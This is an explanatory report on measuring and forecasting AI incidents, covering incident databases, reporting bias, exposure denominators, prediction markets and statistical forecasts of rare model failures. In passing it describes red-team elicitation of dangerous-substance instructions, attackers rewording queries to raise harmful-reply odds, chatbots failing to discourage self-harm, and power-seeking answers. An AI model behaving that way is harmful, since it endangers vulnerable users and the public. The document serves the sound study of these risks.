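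NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVEs shouldn't cover such behaviour. It compares a model to a database that answers every query it receives, so if an attacker extracts private data, the fault lies with the application that let the query through. NVIDIA also argues that giving each model a CVE for being open to jailbreaks would only restate a weakness that all models share. It allows one possible exception, for a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned, because people can identify and avoid that specific model file. NVIDIA makes AI hardware and models, so it has an interest in a narrow definition, but its point about shared weaknesses is strong.

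Cattell and colleagues propose judging each model by what its developer says it should do. The developer would publish the model's purpose and known limits, and any unexpected behaviour outside them would count as a flaw. A report would include a set of inputs and the outputs that the model shouldn't have given. If the developer rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at confidential data. Accepted flaws would go on a public list called Common Flaws and Exposures.

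This would make some jailbreaks testable. Suppose a developer promises that its model refuses at least 99% of requests for help with fraud. A researcher draws 200 requests at random from an agreed set, and the model helps with 12. If the promise were true, 12 or more failures would occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 such tests. Drawing the requests at random answers the objection that the researcher picked unusual ones.

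AVID has already given an identifier to a biased output. The entry, reproduced by Krawczyk and colleagues, concerns an open model that rates text as positive or negative. Its rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" varied with the country. Anyone can download the model and repeat the test, which is impossible with a hosted model that has since changed. Cattell and colleagues propose saving the evidence for each accepted flaw and retesting later versions automatically. The dated results would show a forecaster which flaws were still open on a given day.

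The proposal's main weakness is that developers could keep flaws from being listed by promising less. For example, Cattell and colleagues would let a developer state that a language model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. They suggest extending the scope to any use that becomes common, but somebody would have to decide what counts as common.

Forecasters would also need to know which listed flaws had led to harm. A sensor log can show which software flaw an attacker tried to exploit, but a news story about a scam rarely identifies the model the scammers used, let alone the jailbreak.

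## Why can counts of AI incidents not be read as rates?

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{reporting probability}$$

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per opportunity, and the reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event is recorded.

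Imagine that people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, that one in 10,000 causes harm, and that a database records a tenth of the harms. That makes 1,000 harms and 100 records. The next year, the database has 200 records. Meanwhile, exposure has tripled to 30 million conversations, and growing press interest has raised the reporting probability by half, to 15%. The harm rate must have changed by a factor of

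$$\frac{2}{3 \times 1.5} \approx 0.44$$

Each conversation is less than half as dangerous as before, even though the number of records has doubled. Total harms have still risen by a third, to about 1,333, because people are having many more conversations.

Someone who has only the counts can't work this out, because many other histories would also double them:

| What changed | Exposure | Harm rate | Reporting probability | Records | Total harm |
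|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | × 3 | × 0.44 | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 1.33 |
| More use | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| More dangerous systems | × 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| More press coverage | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 | × 1 |
| More use, more danger, less coverage | × 2 | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 2 | × 4 |

Collecting counts for more months doesn't help, because each month adds three unknowns along with its count. A forecaster can still predict the count, but the prediction wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous.

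### Which harms reach the record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

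Losses compound across the six stages. If 70% of harms get through each stage, only 12% get through all six. If 80% got through each stage instead, 26% would get through all six, so the count would more than double with no change in the amount of harm.

The stages also make some kinds of harm more likely to be recorded than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot can go viral and reach a database within days. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern.

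Companies add little to the public record of AI incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents to the US financial filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. The record therefore depends on who else looks for incidents and reports them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts "track who publishes", and its largest block of records comes from a single research site.

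### Incidents that arrive late

Reporting lag is a fourth distortion. If only 60% of the second year's incidents in the chatbot example had reached the database by the time of the count, the count would be 120 instead of 200, and the doubling would look like a 20% rise.

The latest months of a series therefore tend to look safer than they were, and older totals keep growing. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that AIID's figures for past years may change.

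In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the reporting delay for two kinds of incident in AIID. The delay averaged 170 days for driverless cars. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day and the average was 17 days, with 97.7% of incidents reported within four months. These figures probably measure the time until news reports appeared, rather than until the incidents were added to AIID, since its editors often add events months or years after they happened.

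Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays by nowcasting, which means dividing the latest count by the share of cases that normally arrive by that point. If a fifth of a month's incidents are usually known by the end of the month, and the database has three, the estimate is 15. One more report would raise it to 20, so the newest estimates are very noisy. The method also assumes that delays stay the same, which is false if an editor spends a month searching old newspapers for incidents.

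### Harm per what?

Turning a count into a rate requires a denominator that measures exposure. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls this the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field and compares four areas.

Incident rates are easiest to calculate for driverless cars, because regulators require companies to report crashes and miles driven is an obvious measure of exposure. Santoro thinks the problem largely doesn't exist here, but even mileage may have to be estimated. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes in US regulatory records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. An industry association's mileage figures stopped in May 2025, so the researchers estimated the rest from mileage announced by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company. To do this, they estimated Waymo's share of the industry by averaging 49% and 68%.

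The estimated mileage was 57 million in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles. Using 49% alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4, and using 68% alone would give about 7.5, so the rate fell either way. But the 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports, which approximates its share of miles only if its cars crash about as often per mile as other companies' cars.

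For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do harm. Nobody records any of these. Counting the users of deepfake software would miss many of the people at risk. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Almendralejo, Spain, where students used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates who had never used it.

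For hiring software, a useful denominator would be the number of hiring decisions that AI influences, but employers don't have to disclose it. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but the number of companies doesn't measure how many opportunities for discrimination there are.

An AI incident rate in health care has at least three possible denominators. The narrowest is a single model output, such as a risk score, whether or not a doctor sees it. The next is a decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation. The broadest is any patient encounter in which an AI system is active. The choice can matter a lot. In a hypothetical hospital, harms rise from 20 in the first year to 30 in the second, after it installs software that recalculates patients' risk scores more often.

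| Denominator | First year | Second year | Harm rate, first year | Harm rate, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 40,000 | 60,000 | 0.5 per 1,000 | 0.5 per 1,000 |
| Model outputs | 2 million | 6 million | 10 per million | 5 per million |

The same harms give a rate that rises, stays level or falls, depending on which of the three denominators one uses. Santoro doesn't choose one, but notes that hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions directly if their electronic records flagged them. That count is probably the best denominator for a forecast meant to help clinicians, because it covers the moments when AI can affect care. Showing that AI caused the harm would still require a comparison with similar patients treated without it.

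### Asking a narrower question

Santoro advises a project run by AIID, MIT FutureTech and the non-profit Arcadia Impact. Researchers from the same three groups have tried different ways to work around the problem in two papers, Mengesha et al. and Abraham et al.

Mengesha and colleagues begin by replacing "Is AI getting more harmful?" with a monitoring question in four parts, which they call SORT:

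- **Subject:** who or what is at risk.
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm.
- **Risk event:** the harm to count.
- **Timeframe:** the period to count it over.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best available tier of evidence. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics. Tier 3 is a range estimated by experts. In tier 4, the analyst abstains because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. Confidence in the result is based on the weaker of the two estimates.

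The two trends give one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising |
| Receding | Falling | Falling |

If the analyst can't establish either trend, the question is unclassifiable. The chatbot example at the start of this section would be labeled "mitigating" even though total harm rose by a third, so readers need to see the estimates alongside the label.

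### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study concerns conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

The researchers first used a language model to search AIID. For each matching entry, the model estimated the lowest and highest number of harmful conversations described, and the software added up these estimates. The search found two matches for 2024, each about one person, which gave a count of two. For 2025 it found 12 matches, which gave a count between 10,014 and 110,025.

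Six of those 12 entries describe individual people, and three describe safety tests that produced harmful replies. The other three are general stories that each cover many possible cases: a psychologists' warning, OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a story about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The last two account for nearly all of the total. OpenAI's estimate is also closer to a measure of exposure than of harm, since a user can show such signs and get a good reply.

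Read literally, these figures mean that harm rose at least 5,000-fold in a year. The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one case from 2024 and three from 2025 remained after the researchers removed general stories and duplicates.

The databases could therefore provide only a minimum, so the researchers used usage data to get a better estimate. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to all chatbots in both years, using estimates of ChatGPT's US audience and its share of web traffic. They estimated from OpenAI's tests of successive models that about 60% of replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

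| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The result is "mitigating", with medium confidence. Harmful conversations increased, but more slowly than the conversations in which they could occur. (The paper prints the final division upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives roughly the right answer.)

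Nearly all of the improvement comes from OpenAI's own tests. The 2024 harm rate is the assumed 60%, and the 2025 rate is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by use. OpenAI ran those tests on challenging conversations, so the share of harmful replies in ordinary ones may be much lower, and the total of 4 million may be much too high. The trend is more believable than the total, provided other companies' chatbots improved as ChatGPT did. Results could also be worse than the trend suggests for teenagers or users of companion apps, groups the researchers suggest studying separately.

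The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their software gave weights of 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating" and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". The software moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt, so these weights aren't ordinary probabilities. Without that step, the same assumptions give about 82%, 14% and 4%. Nobody could check the calibration of either set without a later, better measurement of what happened.

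Other questions ended in abstention, which is sensible because a number would have hidden how little anyone knows. For wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, AIID had six matching entries in both 2022 and 2024, but the harm count rose from six to somewhere between 15 and 71, and nobody knows how many searches state and local police run. AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies and deepfake investment scams could not be classified either, partly because unsuccessful attacks usually go unreported.

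### News records against mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues tried to infer the stage that a type of incident has reached, as epidemiologists do with a disease. They define six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means the harm persists at a steady level. Their rules assign each month a phase based on how the count compares with its average and whether it is rising.

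Driverless cars are a rare case where this can be tested, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The researchers applied the same rules to AIID's driverless-car incidents and to the state's collision reports, and compared the results over 85 months.

The phases matched in 15.3% of months, or 13 of the 85. Some matches would occur by luck, and given how often each phase appeared in each series, the expected figure was 9.7%, or about eight months. Cohen's kappa divides the excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

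$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.062$$

Agreement was barely better than chance, so AIID was almost useless for identifying the phase in the official data. The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.123. Shifting AIID's series by two months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199.

The test was somewhat harsh because AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. The rules labelled those months "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that never appeared in the collision data, so none of them could match. In the other 39 months the phases agreed a third of the time. If the official phases were equally common in those months, that would give a kappa of about 0.15, which is still poor.

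The two sources also record somewhat different events. AIID's series covers places outside California and includes allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which would not appear in a collision report. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from what counts as an incident, and some from which incidents make the news.

The robotaxi company Cruise is the clearest example of a misleading count. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended its service. Exposure fell sharply, and Cruise's reported collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID records didn't reflect this change. Their average risk score for driverless cars was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, although the difference was small enough to be chance. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to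 press coverage.

### What expert reading added

The researchers then read AIID's reports as an expert on driverless cars might. They left out Tesla incidents, because a human driver was supervising, and focused on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents would mostly reflect changes in miles driven. They identified three turning points in the reports: Waymo's first incident (February 2016), Cruise's arrival (marked by a crash in June 2022), and Cruise's exit (October 2023).

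Abraham and colleagues match the last two to shifts in the collision data that their statistical analysis of AIID had missed. The match is loose because the nearest shifts in the official series came six and two months earlier, in December 2021 and August 2023. The readers had already studied the official data, so this shows how experts could use the database but doesn't test how well they would do.

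In the reports, they found changes in exposure rather than in the danger of each mile. That is still useful because a news story about a company entering or leaving a city contains information that a monthly count leaves out. A fairer test would give the reports to experts who hadn't seen the collision data and compare the experts' dates with the official ones.

### Deepfakes, with nothing to check against

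There is no mandatory record of deepfake incidents. Abraham and colleagues tried to adjust counts of 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 for exposure and press attention. They measured exposure by counting the stars (a kind of bookmark) that eight open-source deepfake tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. They used Google searches for "deepfake" as a proxy for press attention.

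The researchers found one lasting shift, in March 2022, after which the adjusted risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for 43 months. The raw counts didn't surge until 2023. The researchers conclude that deepfake incidents moved from a dormant phase to an endemic one, and report that the finding held when they changed many of their settings.

Stars are an imperfect proxy for use because they measure programmers' interest in a tool and miss commercial apps altogether. The model also fits a smooth curve through time, so its "adjusted risk" is the departure from that curve, not the level of danger.

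A more sensitive setting, which the researchers consider less stable, divides the same series into five periods instead of three and puts the start of the rise in January 2023. The last eight months had the most incidents of any period, but their rate falls back below the researchers' threshold for the dormant phase, partly because the tools had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether this reflects lower risk or just a growing denominator. The data can't show which, because stars are such an indirect measure of exposure.

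### Assuming that the bias stays the same

If the reporting probability is unknown but constant, it cancels out of a comparison between two years. Dividing the ratio of the two years' records by the ratio of their exposure then gives the change in the harm rate. In the chatbot example, reporting had improved, so this method would give 2/3, or 0.67, instead of the true 0.44. It would correctly show that the harm rate fell but would understate the fall.

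*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), similarly uses a ratio of incidents to usage for the most advanced AI. This ratio adjusts for how much the systems are used, but not for what share of incidents gets reported. If it falls, the systems may have become safer, or journalists may have lost interest in routine failures.

Databases sometimes change their methods, as the OECD monitor did when it switched to language models, so a range is safer than a single estimate. If the reporting probability in the chatbot example could have changed by anything from a halving to a doubling, the new harm rate is between 0.33 and 1.33 times the old one. A range also shows how much reporting would have to change to reverse the conclusion. In this example, the harm rate fell unless the reporting probability dropped by a third or more. *Quantifying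 Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds of this kind, which widen as the share of unreported incidents grows.

### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Combining databases doesn't solve the problem. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor without removing duplicates, so some incidents count more than once. But the duplicates are useful, because the overlap between two lists can help estimate how many incidents are on neither.

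Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to find unrecorded deaths. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* compares official records with church records. If $a$ cases are on both lists, $b$ only on the first and $c$ only on the second, the estimated number on neither is

$$x = \frac{bc}{a}$$

Suppose one AI incident database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 are in both. Then $a$ = 60, $b$ = 240 and $c$ = 140, so $x$ = 560. Adding the 440 known incidents gives a total of 1,000. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 300 / 0.3 = 1,000.

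That works only if being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. AI incident databases almost certainly fail this test, because they rely on many of the same news stories. Imagine that there really are 1,000 incidents, but only 500 make the news. One database picks up 60% of those and the other 40%, so they again have 300 and 200 entries. The expected overlap is now 500 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 120, and the formula gives

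$$x = \frac{180 \times 80}{120} = 120$$

The estimated total is 500. This includes the incidents that made the news but reached neither database, but omits all 500 that never made the news. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that this kind of dependence between sources always lowers the estimate.

Failing to match incidents across databases raises the estimated total. If researchers recognised only 60 of the 120 shared incidents because the databases described the rest differently, they would calculate a total of 1,000, which would be correct only by coincidence.

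*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out that two lists alone aren't enough to tell whether they are independent. The French review recommends at least three sources. For AI, the third should not depend on the press, which makes insurance claims or hospital records suitable. The Bohol researchers found that two official sources were closely linked, so they merged them before the comparison. Merging AIID with the OECD monitor and comparing the result with insurance claims would be a better test than comparing AIID with the monitor.

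### Surveys and usage data

A survey can directly measure how likely people are to report a harm by asking a random sample whether they suffered it and whether they reported it. Mengesha and colleagues cite research that found only about 4.8% of US victims of mass-market fraud complain to the government or a consumer body. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Multiplying these counts by about 20 to account for unreported cases gives roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

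The surveys behind the 4.8% date from 2005 to 2017, before these scams existed. Using the same figure for both years also assumes that victims' willingness to complain didn't change. If 6% complained in 2025, the number of victims would have risen by about 18% rather than by almost half. Victims may not know that AI was involved. Surveys are also little use for rare harms, since a sample of 10,000 people would probably miss a harm that affects one person in 100,000.

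Developers have the best data on exposure to chatbots, and OpenAI's figures made the self-harm estimate possible. But a company decides what to measure and when to publish it, and can change its definitions between releases. OpenAI gave some of its percentages only in graphs or as relative changes, and published nothing comparable for models before GPT-4o. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, Google hadn't published an equivalent figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. If each large company published monthly counts of relevant conversations, using a fixed definition and with an outside check on a random sample of replies, those counts would replace most of the assumptions in the self-harm estimate.

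## What forecasts of AI incidents have been made, and how were they tested?

People already forecast incidents in aviation, shipping and public health, but Sidhu and colleagues list forecasting AI incidents as an open problem. Several groups have tried it. Some forecast the total number of AI incidents in a year, and others forecast how often one chatbot will misbehave.

### Yearly totals

In November 2025, a team at a hackathon hosted by the research organisation Apart Research built a model of the yearly number of incidents in AIID, and revised it in January 2026. The team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. Without its refinements, the model is

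$$\ln \lambda_t = a + bt + c\max(0,\,t-2021)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the expected number of incidents that happened in year $t$. The count grows by a factor of $e^b$ a year up to 2021 and $e^{b+c}$ a year after that. The team put the break at 2021 because recorded incidents rose sharply from about then. It also gave recent years more weight.

The 2025 data were incomplete, so the team estimated the full-year total, as in nowcasting, by dividing the count so far by the share of a typical year's incidents that had arrived by the same month. A second model split each total among seven risk domains, using labels that MIT's language model had assigned, and gave extra weight to domains whose share had recently jumped.

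| | 2024, recorded | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 83 | 76 | 118 | 291 | 691 |
| Misinformation | 40 | 64 | 92 | 194 | 419 |
| AI system safety and failures | 40 | 42 | 59 | 111 | 206 |
| All seven domains | 215 | 302 | 438 | 907 | 1,902 |

The forecasts are medians, and the 90% interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500. The team described this as a 6- to 11-fold rise, which is measured from the 2024 count of 215. The rise from the team's own 2025 estimate is 4- to 8-fold.

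The team tested the model by forecasting each of three past years using only data from earlier years. The baseline was the average of the previous three years, scaled up by the average growth rate.

| Year | Recorded | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |

The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for the baseline. But the baseline was closer in two of the three years, and the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024. The team argues that accuracy matters most when incidents surge, which is reasonable, but the evidence comes from a single surge. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the team chose the 2021 break after seeing the later data.

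The intervals are even harder to judge, because the team adjusted them to fit the test years. A pure Poisson model with an expected count of 120 has a standard deviation of 11, which would make the 149 incidents of 2023 very unlikely. The team therefore ran simulations with extra uncertainty about growth. With the amount of extra uncertainty set to about 0.60, the intervals contained two of the three recorded counts, and at 0.686 they contained all three. The team called the intervals at 0.686 well calibrated and slightly conservative.

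Three years are too few to show that the intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. With three tests, coverage can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so no setting could have produced the 90% target. Intervals with true coverage of 90% would contain all three outcomes 73% of the time, but intervals with true coverage of only 50% would still do so 12.5% of the time. The team also tuned the intervals on these same years, so containing all three outcomes is a result of the tuning and doesn't test it.

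The interval for 2030 also looks too narrow, unless the team measured its width differently from the widths in the backtest. The backtest's one-year-ahead intervals had an average relative width of 1.68, so an interval around a count of 200 would span more than 330 incidents. The width of the 2030 interval is only about two-thirds of its median, although a forecast five years ahead should be less certain than a forecast one year ahead.

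AIID's growth since then doesn't show whether the forecasts were right, because the forecasts count incidents by when they happened, not by when editors added them. Editors added 466 incidents in the year to July 2026, more than the forecasts of 302 for 2025 and 438 for 2026, but only about a third of the latest three months' additions, roughly 50, were new events. At that pace, 2026 would have about 200 incidents, less than half the forecast, though editors will keep adding incidents from 2026 for years.

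Even the count for 2024 differs between sources. Stanford University's AI Index lists 233 incidents, 18 more than the team's figure. That gap is larger than the model's error for that year. To be checkable, a forecast of AIID's totals must specify the date on which someone will download the database and count the incidents.

The team acknowledges that it forecasts the number of recorded incidents, which can rise without any increase in harm. It also notes that one person compiled half of the reports, that the model doesn't account for new laws, and that growth can't continue forever. A regulator might use the forecast to decide how many staff to hire to read incident reports, but not which AI systems to inspect.

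### Questions put to forecasters

Forecasters on websites and expert panels can estimate the probability of events that have never happened, which a model fitted to past counts can't do. On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probabilities, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The final combined forecast from 84 users was about 0.5%. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs in some...* (2023) asked whether language models would play an important part in a major cyberattack by the same deadline. The final forecast from 132 users was 0.4%. Both questions resolved "no".

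The 0.5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.000025, but a constant forecast of 0% would have scored better. If each event had a 20% chance, there would still have been a 64% chance that neither happened. Both probabilities were also final ones, from when the questions had little or no time left. A fairer test would score the forecasts from 2023.

Most of the other questions are still open, and their answers depend heavily on wording. One question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, is *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* Its rules count each death as $10 million of damage and exclude ordinary software bugs and simple narrow systems such as speech recognition. Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by...* has very few traders and resolves based on an official report or a credible story in a major news outlet.

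*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) ran in May and June 2026. LEAP regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record).

| Forecasters | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, October 2025 | AI directly causes $1 billion of damage or 100 deaths | End of 2030 | 71% |
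| Metaculus | AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 40% |
| Manifold | AI is blamed for 1,000 deaths | End of 2035 | 73% |
| LEAP experts | AI-driven event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP superforecasters | Same | End of 2050 | 70% |
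| LEAP public | Same | End of 2050 | 35% |

LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that their event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. That implies a roughly 31% chance of the event by 2035, well under half the chance Manifold's traders gave a similar event by 2030. The groups may disagree less than these figures suggest, because a software failure that cost $2 billion and killed nobody would count on Manifold but fall far short of LEAP's $100 billion.

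How a forecasting question resolves can also depend on its wording. LEAP asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

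*What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, another Manifold market, comes closest to a set of forecasts for different kinds of incident. In May 2025 it had 13 active options. Traders gave 77% to a deadly accident involving a self-driving car with a driver present, 70% to an incident caused by prompt injection, 47% to a serious incident attributable to a misaligned AI agent, and 33% to a death caused by an AI medical system. The 13 probabilities add up to 6.9, so about seven of the events should happen if the traders were calibrated. If the events were independent, chance alone could easily produce anything from four to ten. Some of them overlap, which widens the range further.

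One commenter objected that nothing would ever meet the market's requirement for a direct and unambiguous link to AI, and suggested using AIAAIC's or the OECD's records instead. The market's creator promised to look at both but kept the final decision, so two honest judges could score the same forecasts differently. Using a database would make the rule clearer, but forecasters would then have to predict what its editors or software would include.

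LEAP's questions about cybercrime have a better source, the FBI's annual figure for reported losses, which was nearly $21 billion for 2025. The median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly, rising to $46 billion and $70 billion respectively by 2031. The FBI will publish a figure for each year whether or not anything dramatic happens, so forecasters can be scored repeatedly. But the figure covers all cybercrime that victims report, with or without AI. Only one of the two scenarios can happen, so half of these forecasts will never be tested.

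### From a thousand test queries to a million

Developers can also forecast failures by testing the model itself, but they might test only thousands of queries before release, while users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the worst failures in a large deployment from a small test in which nothing went wrong.

One forecasting method first replaces each query's pass or fail result with the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. If a model refuses a dangerous query 999 times in 1,000 and answers it once, the query has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. A query that seems safe in a single test can therefore show how close the model is to failing.

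Next they look at the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that these should follow a regular pattern. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and assume that among high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. They fit the line to the top ten scores and extend it. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then

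$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

(The paper prints the last formula with a minus sign before $b$, which doesn't follow from the line above it.)

The formula is easier to follow with probabilities written as powers of ten. Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. In an invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third each time:

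| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·¹⁹ | 6.5% |

The developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the rest. Jones and colleagues can also estimate the chance that at least one reply in a deployment is harmful. They use the same product formula that combines the EPSS scores of several flaws on one machine.

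Researchers tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 computer-written queries for each. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability that any single query would elicit the instructions among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250.

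Jones and colleagues describe their forecasts as high-quality and report that 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so they were biased toward overestimates, which are safer than underestimates.

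Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, probably in part because the probabilities were already high and had less room to rise. The method also predicted well how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions, though such answers may not reflect what a model does in practice.

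These forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of query as the test contains. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt type that occurs once in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. If those prompts are much more dangerous than the rest, the line fitted to the test results won't reflect that.

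They also tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one example by a factor of about 60. They propose training models so that their worst failures follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, a password game and a simple grid with traps, this training cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

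In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a second model rewrote harmful queries 25 times, and some of these small changes in wording changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. An attacker who keeps rewording a request is therefore not drawing at random from the developer's test set.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested forecasts against what its models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove the old model's last reply, and have the new model write another. A third model grades the new replies, and the share it marks as misbehaviour is the forecast. To test the forecast, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model after release.

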